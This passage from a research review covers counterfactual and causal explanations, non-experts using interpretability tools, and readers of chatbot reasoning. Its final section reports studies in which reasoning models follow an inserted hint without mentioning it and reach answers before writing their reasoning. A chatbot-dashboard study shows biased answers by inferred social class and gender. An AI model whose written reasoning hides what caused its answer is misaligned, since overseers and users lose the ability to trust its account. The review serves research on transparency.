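The satisfaction and trust scores are sums of eight ratings from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures cover all 80 cases, so the causal group got about two more cases right than the control group, and the counterfactual group about four more. Only the counterfactual group's advantage over the control group was statistically significant. Warren, Keane and Byrne also found a reliable trend across the three groups and took it as a sign that explanations in general are better than none. But the difference between the counterfactual and control groups could produce such a trend alone, so the trend is weak evidence that causal statements help.

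The control group also learned the right answer to each of the first 40 cases, so the experiment measured what an explanation adds to examples with known answers. A loan applicant usually has only one example, her own, and might find an explanation either more or less useful than the participants did.

People liked causal statements less than counterfactuals, and perhaps less than no explanation at all, though the second difference could be chance. Warren, Keane and Byrne suggest that the causal statement adds no new information. John's 4 units were already on the screen, while the counterfactual supplied a second value on the other side of the limit. This is plausible but can't be the whole reason, because Celar's counterfactuals contained no second number, only phrases such as "more units" or "fewer units", and people still found them more helpful than causal statements.

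*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), Warren's doctoral thesis, adds two experiments, with 136 and 211 people. Overall, counterfactuals again improved understanding slightly more than causal statements did, and people preferred them.

These explanations each covered a single decision, and a complete set of rules may help people more. *Features of Explainability* cites a study in which people who had a system's causal rules predicted its output quickly and accurately. They did worse when they had to work out whether changing one input would change the output.

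### Full stomachs and body weights

Warren, Keane and Byrne also compared SafeLimit's categorical features, which take one of a few separate values (gender and stomach fullness), with its continuous features, which vary along a scale (weight, units and drinking time). In the second set of 40 cases, where participants were told which feature to consider, they were more accurate on the categorical features. Only accuracy on the categorical features had improved since the first set.

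The paper suggests that a bank should tell a customer to move her credit score from "bad" to "good" rather than from 3.4 to 4.6. It notes that none of the more than 100 published methods for generating counterfactuals prioritizes categorical features. Many convert them into numbers so that the algorithm can treat all features alike.

However, the improvement was no larger for people who had explanations than for the control group. It seems to have come from practice with the app. The way the researchers chose the cases may also offer a simpler explanation. They kept a case for "gender" only if switching the person's gender would change the app's answer. The app used the Widmark equation, a standard approximation that gives a woman a higher blood alcohol level than a man of the same weight who drank the same amount. So in every gender case, a woman must have been over the limit and a man under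 it. Anyone who noticed this could answer all of those cases correctly. No equally simple rule would work for weight, because people of the same weight could be over or under the limit depending on how much they drank.

The result may therefore mean only that people can learn a two-way rule when somebody tells them which rule to apply. This experiment doesn't show whether "bad to good" would help a loan applicant more than "3.4 to 4.6". An applicant told to reach "good" would also need to know where "good" starts.

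### Holding two possibilities in mind

Psychologists have a theory that counterfactuals feel more informative than statements of cause because they lead people to picture two situations instead of one. For example, people who are told that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach picture only what happened. When told that he would have been over the limit on an empty stomach, they picture both that situation and the real one, which the sentence implies. On this theory, counterfactuals give people more to reason with but take more effort to understand, because people have to keep both situations in mind and compare them.

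*Features of Explainability* describes an eye-tracking study in which people who heard a causal statement looked at a single image, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several. It also describes a study in which people thinking about an imagined bad event came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones, which is consistent with causal explanations being easier to produce. Finally, it reports that people find it harder to say whether changing a system's input would change its recommendation than to predict the original recommendation. But that last finding is about working out a counterfactual, and reading one that somebody else has worked out may be much easier.

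The theory accounts well for the ratings but less well for the predictions. Warren, Keane and Byrne expected the additional possibility to give counterfactuals an advantage over causal statements, but the difference they found was too small to distinguish from chance. One reason may be that a second possibility adds only one example. A reader who learns that John would have been under the limit with 3 units still can't tell whether a lighter woman who drank 3 units in half the time would be under it too. With five features, the number of units that puts someone over the limit varies from person to person, so a reader would need many pairs of actual and counterfactual cases to work out the pattern.

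*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) compared counterfactuals, which describe how things could have turned out differently, with "prefactuals", which describe how they could turn out differently in future. Both helped people understand a mock decision app equally well, and people were equally satisfied with them. On this evidence, a bank could write "if you make no more than one late payment next year" without reducing understanding or satisfaction, and the explanation would sound more like advice.

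In five experiments on risky choices, Dai also found that participants tended to give up the usual choice for an unusual one proposed by an AI when the proposal came with a counterfactual explanation. Without the explanation, they were reluctant to switch, and more so when the proposal came from an AI than from a human expert. Dai takes this as a sign that the explanation led them to consider alternatives. But a counterfactual could presumably also make people more willing to accept a bad proposal.

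### A range instead of a single value

If one alternative value is too little information, a range of values might be better. A "point" counterfactual for Dana names a single set of changes, such as one late payment instead of three. An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature, such as up to one late payment and an income between £24,000 and £30,000. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. A third group saw an importance score for each feature, and a control group saw no explanation.

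In the first part, participants estimated a house's true price after seeing its details and the AI's predicted price. All but the control group also saw an explanation. Only the group given interval counterfactuals was significantly closer to the true price than the control group. In the second part, participants saw only the house's details and estimated both its true price and the AI's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. In the third part, participants chose whether to rely on the AI's estimate or their own, and the interval group chose the AI's more often than the control group did. That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten details about the house.

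Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations are clearly superior in improving both understanding of the model and trust in it. But intervals gave no measurable advantage in the second part, which tested whether people could predict the model. In the first part, participants could see the AI's price, and the interval group may have done better because they stayed closer to it. The third part showed that people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so staying closer to the AI's price would probably have helped anyone, whether or not they understood where it came from. The interval group also relied more on the AI in the third part, which fits this explanation.

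The experiment also did not show that intervals are better than the other explanations. Intervals had a significant advantage over the control group and point counterfactuals narrowly missed significance, but the differences among the three kinds of explanation were not significant. It would take a larger study to find out whether intervals are better.

### Why is the meeting room locked?

People's preferences also depend on what they are trying to do. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) studied automated homes and offices, where fixed rules control the lights, blinds and doors. They showed 17 people six puzzling scenes, such as a locked meeting room or a speaker that had come on by itself. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation.

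Participants preferred neither kind of explanation overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but also ranked them last more often. They favoured causal explanations under time pressure, which fits the idea that these take less effort. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation, especially if the counterfactual mentioned something they could do. On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of the causal explanations 4.24 and that of the counterfactuals 2.94. They rated the content almost equally, at 3.53 for the causal explanations and 3.65 for the counterfactuals.

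These figures are only suggestive because the study had just 17 participants, all recruited through personal contacts. The two explanations of a scene also often differed in content as well as wording. In one scene, the causal explanation was that the speaker remained off "because no rule was executed", which is true of almost any inactive device, whereas the counterfactual at least mentioned a meeting. In another, the causal explanation for dim lights was that only one person was in the room, whereas the counterfactual was about connecting a device to the projector. Participants may therefore have preferred one fact over the other, rather than one type of explanation. Celar's matched sentences avoid this problem, although they are about drivers and chemicals that the participants would never encounter.

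Trapp and colleagues did not test whether people could predict what the speaker or the blinds would do next. Their results can help a designer choose wording that people will accept, but a resident who likes an explanation may be no better at predicting what the speaker will do.

### Liking an explanation and using it

People can prefer an explanation that leaves them worse off. In a 2025 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked people to act as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had turned down for paid internships. The counsellors chose courses for each student to take before applying again. The students were struggling to pay their rent, so they needed to be accepted quickly. Some refusal letters contained a counterfactual, which showed one set of skill ratings that the algorithm would have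 accepted. Others contained only a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most. Like a causal statement, this list names factors but gives no threshold.

Of the 100 participants in the first experiment, 74% preferred the counterfactuals to the lists, but the new applications succeeded about equally often with both (78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with lists). The counterfactual led to very slightly faster plans when the courses it suggested were available early. But when those courses would take three semesters and a two-semester plan existed, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with lists. Most people followed the counterfactual closely, even though it was only one of seven ways to succeed. With the list, they had to make their own plan, and more of them considered the timetable.

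Showing two counterfactuals instead of one raised the success rate above the rate with the lists, but the plans were still slower when the timetable didn't suit the advice. In another comparison, 76% of participants preferred a bar chart of the skills' importance to the plain list. The chart did not significantly improve their success rate, and it made plans slightly slower when the most important courses came late.

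Ratings of understanding, like ratings of satisfaction, can be a poor guide to what people actually understand. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 non-experts one of three interfaces for exploring counterfactuals. Participants with the simplest interface reported the best understanding, but the three groups did equally well on a test. *Features of Explainability* cites a more worrying result from a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Users who saw rules contrasting one recommendation with another felt that they understood the system better than users without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

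A study that measures only satisfaction can therefore mislead in either direction. It would have made the insulin rules look like a success, and it might have led Warren, Keane and Byrne to conclude that causal statements were worse than saying nothing, even though the people who read them predicted at least as well as the control group. Satisfaction still matters, because an applicant annoyed by the first line of a letter may not read the second. But a bank that wants to know whether Dana understands its model has to show her another application and ask what the model would decide.

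## Can non-experts use an account of what happens inside a model?

Causal statements and counterfactuals connect a model's output to its input but leave out the internal steps that a mechanistic explanation describes. Researchers can now show some of these steps in ordinary words for language models, the networks behind chatbots, and a few have given their tools to people with no training. In a controlled comparison, people who looked at a language model's internal states scored no better on a quiz than people who studied its general design. The clearest gains come from a much simpler model, whose whole mechanism fits in a bar chart.

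### How a language model produces its next word

Given the text "The Colosseum is in the city of", a language model produces "Rome" in roughly these steps:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Llama, a family of models from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum".
2. The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers.
3. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts every list. An operation called attention lets the list for one token take in information from the lists for earlier tokens, but never from later ones.
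4. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Here "Rome" comes out on top.
5. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Researchers call the list of numbers at one token and one layer an activation. Step 4 also applies at the earlier tokens, so the model predicts what follows "The", what follows "The Colosseum", and so on. A chatbot's user sees only the finished reply.

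### Reading a prediction before it is finished

The logit lens applies the conversion in step 4 after every layer, to find out which token the model would produce if it had to stop there. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the activation at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ for the table of numbers that turns an activation into one score per token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens computes

$$p_i^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^{\ell}),$$

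where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $\ell$ is the last layer, this is the model's real prediction. At earlier layers it is an estimate that the model itself never computes.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) processes the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". After layer 20, the top reading of the activation at "Tower" is "France", and the third is "Paris". That activation can't depend on later words, so the model has this information before it reaches "is in the city of".

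The lens is only a rough guide. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high at layer 20, and information the model relies on may not appear as a word.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. It takes three runs. In the first, the model reads the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and produces "Paris", and the researcher saves the activation at "Tower" after layer 20. In the second, the model reads the sentence about the Colosseum and produces "Rome". In the third, the model reads the same Colosseum sentence, but the researcher replaces the activation at the last piece of "Colosseum" after layer 20 with the saved one. The model now produces "Paris".

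Swapping in the saved activation was enough to change the answer, so the activation is a cause inside the model, like the strain signal in Dana's loan. But the swap doesn't show that the information is only there, or that the same spot would matter for a different pair of landmarks. To support a general claim, researchers repeat the swap across many layers, tokens and pairs of sentences.

### Thirteen philosophy students

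Using either technique normally requires programming. Lincroft and colleagues wanted to know whether people without a machine-learning background could benefit from the techniques. They write that earlier research on users had not addressed this question. They began with a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students worked through a tutorial on the logit lens and then investigated a question of their own.

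Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, wrote a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then left "pilot" without a partner. "Steward" ranked high in several middle layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another used a "roses are red" poem to test whether the model plans its rhymes, and found near-rhymes in the middle layers.

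They could not tell what to conclude from these findings. The student with the pilots was unsure how to reach "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior". The worry is reasonable, because one prompt can't show whether the model has a stereotype or merely reacts to a particular list of words. Another student produced more variants than they could read. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was designing an experiment, not the technique. Some of the difficulty was more basic. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the coloured grids in which researchers usually show the results. People were also so confused by the model predicting at every token that discussing it took up much of the session.

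Most students in the workshop reported that they understood more about how language models produce text. Confidence in explaining the process rose for some students and fell for others, mainly those who had been most confident. One student with a background in computer science wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as students realizing they had overestimated their knowledge, as people do when they try to explain how a zipper works. This interpretation is plausible because the same students were making competent observations, but the workshop had no test that could confirm it.

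The researchers then built PatchLens, a website that lets people use both techniques without programming. It shows a grid with one row per token and one column per layer, and each cell contains the word that the logit lens produces there. Clicking on a cell lists the next-ranked words. The user patches by dragging a cell from one sentence's grid onto the other's. Ten more philosophy students tried a first version for two hours and gave it an average usability score of 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68. They couldn't navigate the site without outside help, so Lincroft and colleagues added guidance to it.

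### Learning the general design

The comparison tool for PatchLens was Transformer Explainer, a website that teaches the general design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It runs GPT-2, a small, old language model, and draws the flow of numbers from the input text to the list of likely next tokens. Users can type their own text, open each component to see its arithmetic, and move sliders that make the choice of token more or less random.

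Cho, Kim and colleagues compared their website explaining transformers with a popular blog post and a popular video series (*Transformer Explainer*, 2024). Ninety people who said they did not understand generative AI each studied one of the three for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions, such as why a transformer uses several attention operations side by side. Users of the website got 73.3% right on average, significantly more than either other group.

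People who watched the video rated their understanding about as high as the users of the site did, but their quiz results were as low as those of the blog's readers. One of them rated their understanding 4 out of 5 and then could not remember the details in the quiz. A smooth narration may make people feel that they followed the explanation, which is easy to mistake for being able to explain it themselves.

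The advantage over the blog and the videos is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Cho and colleagues tested only whether their site was better, not whether it was worse, which makes a significant result easier to get. They also removed 38 of the 128 participants, for reasons such as rushing the quiz or failing simple questions about the material. Removing people after they have used a tool can distort a comparison if one tool bores more of them than another. Of the remaining participants, 30% had a background in computer science or information technology.

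What participants learned was also rather general. The quiz covered components that nearly all language models share, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing why a chatbot gave a particular reply. One participant, who could map out the process and knew that the parts moved around one another, described this knowledge as "the equivalent of a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon".

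### Sixty-one people, two tools

Lincroft and colleagues used Prolific to recruit people who had no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in how it works. Most used generative AI several times a week. Of the 61 participants left after exclusions, 32 had worked through a guided tutorial in PatchLens and 29 had used Transformer Explainer. All then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

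| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, 0 to 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The difference in correct answers was −1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. Participants might therefore have answered nearly three fewer questions correctly with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer, or just as many, but PatchLens is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about a third of a question. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for Transformer Explainer.

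Part of the difference may come from vocabulary. The answers to one question all referred to the model's "weights", a word that Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the difference shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start, but adjusting for two of the initial differences between the groups hardly changed the estimate.

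The PatchLens group rated its understanding slightly higher than the others rated theirs, but answered 57% of the questions correctly, against their 67%. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52). The ratings were less useful for distinguishing what a person knew from what they didn't, because 15 people gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics.

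### What a quiz about text generation leaves out

Nobody took the quiz before using a tool, and both groups used one, so the experiment can't show that either tool taught anybody anything. Both groups scored well above the 3.25 correct answers expected from guessing, but regular chatbot users may already have known enough to do that. The experiment allows only an imprecise comparison of the two tools.

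A larger problem is that the test didn't measure whether non-experts could use an account of a model's internals. To be fair to both groups, the researchers asked only about things that either tool could teach. One question was about a model that writes "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin". The correct answer was that the model generates the "99%" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. Other questions asked why a chatbot invents court cases or how its memory feature works. No question asked people to interpret a grid, explain what a swap had shown, or predict the model's output for a new sentence, so even someone who fully understood the Colosseum experiment would have got no credit for it.

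The prompts are the strongest sign that people actively used PatchLens. Its users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch. The other group wrote one, and those in it who typed anything mostly just extended the default sentence. Many PatchLens users adapted prompts from the tutorial. To show that the model has access only to what is in the text, the tutorial used a prompt like "Earlier I told you my favorite color", and one user changed the color to a kind of pet. Another user tried to get the model to continue a false pattern with "Cats are made up of small mice."

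Lincroft and colleagues note that both tools accepted any text, and they infer that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. Another, simpler reason is that PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial included a suggestion that users try one of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Some of the 21 may have been following instructions. Even so, changing one element of a working example is a sensible way to investigate a model.

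The lower mental demand is harder to dismiss, because the difference was statistically significant and PatchLens requires people to do more. Thirteen of the 29 Transformer Explainer users complained about jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with three of the 32 PatchLens users. But about a third of the PatchLens users had trouble operating the site, and one spent a long time dragging and still doubted that it had worked. Showing activations as words seems to have spared people some terminology but given them an unfamiliar display to learn. That may be a good tradeoff, because a confusing display is easier to fix than a confusing subject. However, a tutorial can also feel less demanding because it explains less.

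### When the scores went down

An earlier experiment appeared to show that lessons about language models can backfire. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 people one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or how datasets reflect the views of the people who make them. Some used an interactive tutorial, some read the same content as a static document, and some got no tutorial. In the interactive tutorial on language models, users hid a word in a sentence, saw which words the model predicted for the gap, and watched the predictions change as they edited the surrounding words.

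Scores generally rose on the other three topics but fell on language models in all three groups, significantly in the two that had a tutorial. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they work with probabilities and are less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suspect that the way the lesson presented the model caused the drop, since participants in their own study found the interface harder than the material.

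Both explanations may be unnecessary, because the questions after the lesson differed from those before it. In the interactive group, people first answered a question about a withdrawn tool for summarising scientific papers and later one about a lawyer using ChatGPT to draft a court document. If the second was harder, scores would fall whatever people had learned. The results for fairness suggest that such differences in difficulty were large. Scores rose by 36 points (from 39% to 75%) among people who had no tutorial on fairness, compared with 30 points (from 47% to 77%) in the interactive group.

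The questions also tested judgement about using AI, such as whether a lawyer should check the model's citations, rather than knowledge of the model's internals. People who took the interactive lesson on language models did rate their general knowledge of AI higher afterwards (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56), and so did those who read the static version.

Even when people learn how a model works, they may not use it better. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from adopting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the correct ones. They also cite a two-hour workshop after which students judged a model's answers more accurately. The workshop was longer than the lesson and probably covered different content, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

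### A mechanism that fits in a bar chart

A person can see the entire mechanism of a simple model. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that sorts applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". It weights 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, adds them up and compares the total with fixed limits. If Dana's bank used a model like this, the numbers in her feature attribution would describe the actual calculation.

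The 199 participants, most of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms, each saw one of five displays. The control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four displays differed in two ways. Some showed how the algorithm worked, using a bar chart of weighted attributes that added up to the decision, while others showed only the applicants and the decisions. Some let people change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision, while others offered a fixed set of applicants to browse. The averages below are calculated from the results Cheng and colleagues report.

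| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding out of 7 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable applicants, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable applicants, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

This quiz is much closer to what an applicant needs. People had to predict decisions for new applicants and say which of two changes would help an applicant more. In a few questions, the researchers hid the attributes' names so that people couldn't rely on general beliefs, such as that higher grades are better.

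Cheng and colleagues report that showing people the model's workings added about one correct answer, and letting them adjust the applicants' details added about two. Those figures seem slightly too high, because they match the group averages only if the control group is included in the baseline for both comparisons. When groups differed only in whether they saw the workings, those who saw them got 0.8 more answers right with fixed applicants and 0.6 more with adjustable ones. Neither difference is clearly more than chance on its own, but both are in the same direction. Letting people adjust the applicants added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers, and they spent about four minutes longer on the task.

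Seeing the workings barely raised people's ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complicated the decision was, which made them less confident. Similarly, Zemla and Corral's students felt they understood household devices less when they could see the parts. If the same thing happened here, people who saw the mechanism knew slightly more without feeling that they did, the reverse of what happened to people who watched videos about transformers.

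Even with the best display, people got fewer than eight of 12 questions right about a model that only adds and compares. They could see the complete mechanism, its parts had familiar names, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. People trying to understand a language model have none of these advantages, except that the logit lens gives them some of the names.

In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) were more optimistic about showing non-experts how a model works. They built an interactive model from explicit causal relations, so no second algorithm had to approximate it. They report that 18 non-experts easily understood its inner workings. This model, too, was designed to be readable, and the group was small.

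### A chatbot's picture of its user

Researchers can also pick out a few things from inside a large model and ignore the rest. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a Llama chatbot represents information about its user. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the user's age, gender, education and social class from the chatbot's activations. They put the four readings on a panel next to the chat, with buttons that let users change them. Pressing a button shifts the activations to match, and the chatbot answers again.

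The changes could be large and hard to spot. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people used the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). A wrong reading could still be informative. For example, one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman.

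Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour by pressing the buttons. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives but got only eight days after setting social class to low. Chen, Wu and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias. Three participants received longer or more detailed answers when the chatbot treated them as a man. Many trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were right, but finding biases like these often lowered their trust. Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them at all.

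With the dashboard, people could change an internal cause and see how the chatbot's answer changed, as researchers do with activation patching, and they used it without having to learn about layers or tokens. It is the most promising design in this group, but the evidence for it consists of users' reactions. Nobody tested whether the dashboard helped users predict the chatbot's next answer. Most participants came from science or technology, and nine of the 19 had doctorates.

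Their discoveries have the same weakness as the philosophy students' findings, because one shortened holiday doesn't establish a pattern. The buttons may also exaggerate the effect of a characteristic, because they set it to complete certainty. In an ordinary conversation, the chatbot might have only a slight leaning, which would change the answer only slightly.

### From internal parts to sentences

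Researchers can describe more and more of a model's internals in words. They began with single neurons, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), they have since moved on to features, which are patterns spread across many neurons, and circuits, in which several parts work together. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues cover methods beyond the logit lens, including language models trained to describe activations. They also warn that understanding of models' internals has lagged behind what models can do.

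Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) write that finding a circuit inside a model has become largely automatic, but explaining what its parts do still takes a lot of labour. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, they had AI agents explain the parts of 84 small circuits, most of them built for the purpose. For each part, the agent formed a hypothesis, tested it by intervening in the circuit and wrote a description. The descriptions were useful, but none of the four language models they tried was best throughout. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that mechanistic interpretability has no agreed way to distinguish a faithful explanation from a story that people have imposed on the model, and that it is little used outside research.

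Lay people would not necessarily be able to use better descriptions. The philosophy students could read every word in the grid, but they lacked a way to judge how far a finding applied, which experts get from running many more experiments. People also have to remember a description to use it later, and they are poor at retaining mechanistic detail. Every quiz here came straight after the lesson, so none tested longer-term retention.

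Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, doubt that looking inside a language model is the right way to explain it to its users. They argue that readers may mistake a researcher's label, such as "financial strain", for a concept the model itself uses. They also argue that people understand a system through what they can do with it, and illustrate this with a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day.

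In an example from Pafla and colleagues, a clinic first uses a points rule. An abnormal heart trace and a raised blood marker count 1 point each, an age over 65 counts 0.5, and two points are enough. A nurse whose patient has 1.5 points knows what will happen if the blood test comes back raised. The clinic then switches to a chatbot. When a doctor asks what a single change would do, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. They argue that no amount of fluent reasoning makes up for this, because staff can't check the answer against anything stable.

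The example is invented, but Cheng and colleagues found that people gained more from changing the inputs than from seeing the workings, which supports the second objection. The dashboard also supports it, though it shows that a tool can let people look inside a model and give them something to change. A bank could do the same with Dana's strain signal by letting her edit her application and see how the signal changes, but she would still need to know how much of her score depends on it.

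## Can readers tell from a language model's written reasoning what caused its answer?

Readers are poor at telling which steps mattered in a chatbot's written reasoning. Most people will never patch an activation, but they can often open this reasoning with one click, and unlike the logit lens, it appears to describe the model's steps in plain sentences. In the most direct test, people tried to pick the sentence that a later one depended on and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another experiment, a model's explanation made people much more confident about how it would answer a related question, but only two points more accurate.

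### A memory that reads like an argument

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Writing this text improves the model's answers, and it sounds like a person thinking aloud, with words like "so", "wait" and "therefore". Suppose Dana's bank replaced its scoring model with a chatbot, which wrote, "Her income is modest for a loan this size. Wait, I should check her payment record. She paid three bills late, so I should refuse." Anyone reading this would conclude that the late payments caused the refusal.

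The written steps may have caused the answer, but the text can't establish that they did. Because the model runs again for every token, *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written reasoning as the place where a computation keeps its state between runs, and distinguishes this function from the meaning an English reader finds in the words. Similarly, notes jotted down during a long sum help the person reach the total, but a stranger who reads them as an account of the calculation may misunderstand how it was done.

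The order of the sentences can mislead too. The late payments come just before the refusal, yet the model may have been almost certain to refuse before it wrote anything. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model at each step, having it finish from there 50 times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. If $V(s)$ is the share of such endings before a step $a$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the share after it, the step contributes

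$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

While solving one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first check contributed nothing, but the second, worded very similarly, exposed a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. In a small model's solutions to mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps clearly shifted the share by more than ten points. AI judges that read the text were bad at finding those steps, especially in correct solutions. Du and colleagues did not test people.

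A step can be logically necessary and still have a contribution of zero, because the model would have reached the same answer without writing it down. The late payments on Dana's form could be the real cause of her refusal even if the sentence about them had no effect on the model's answer.

A model's written reasoning does affect its answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models normally included an expected element in over 99% of their responses. When the researchers inserted a hint into the reasoning to steer the models away from that element, the share fell by 73 to 92 percentage points. But *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that most individual reasoning steps are unimportant, including some that look important.

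### Two ways to go wrong

A reasoning trace is faithful if it matches what the model did, but that doesn't determine whether readers draw the right conclusion from it. For example, a printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. An explanation the model wrote after answering might be unfaithful and still help people predict its next answer.

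Omission is the worst kind of unfaithfulness for a reader. In a common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a statement that an expert thinks the answer is B. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so even a careful reader can't tell from the reasoning that the hint caused the answer.

Du and colleagues had a small reasoning model read 100 stories and judge whether each story's author had behaved badly, with and without a hint. Without the hint, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one reasoning step that affected the answer. With the hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of the responses with the hint, the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote out its reasoning, and mentioning the hint would not have changed that.

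Many lay users don't see the model's full written reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal reasoning, the provider's summary of it and the final answer. OpenAI never shows the raw reasoning of its models in that study, and the summary is often empty. So a chatbot's user may be reading a model's summary of reasoning that was itself an uncertain guide to what caused the answer. Researchers mostly study models whose full reasoning text they can get.

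### Which sentence did it depend on?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can trace the dependencies between sentences. They took traces that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school mathematics problems. For a given target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target again with randomness switched off. If the new version meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, let $T$ be the problem and all the reasoning before the target, and let $\text{next}(T)$ be the sentence that the model writes after it. The target depends on an earlier sentence $c$ if

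$$\text{next}(T \setminus c) \neq \text{next}(T),$$

where $T \setminus c$ is the same text without $c$, and the inequality means a difference in meaning, not just in wording. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

Each of the 80 participants, nearly all of whom had a degree, answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw the problem, the reasoning up to the target and four marked sentences, exactly one of which affected the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

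Participants got 29.0% of the questions right, about two more out of 50 than expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better, and neither did people who used AI often. The time spent on a question was not linked to getting it right.

Pooling participants' answers helped only somewhat. On 25 questions, half of the total, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 10 of them.

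One question shows why the task is so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the earlier sentence that restates the sprint's length seems more natural. After the researchers deleted that restatement, the model could still get the length from the problem itself.

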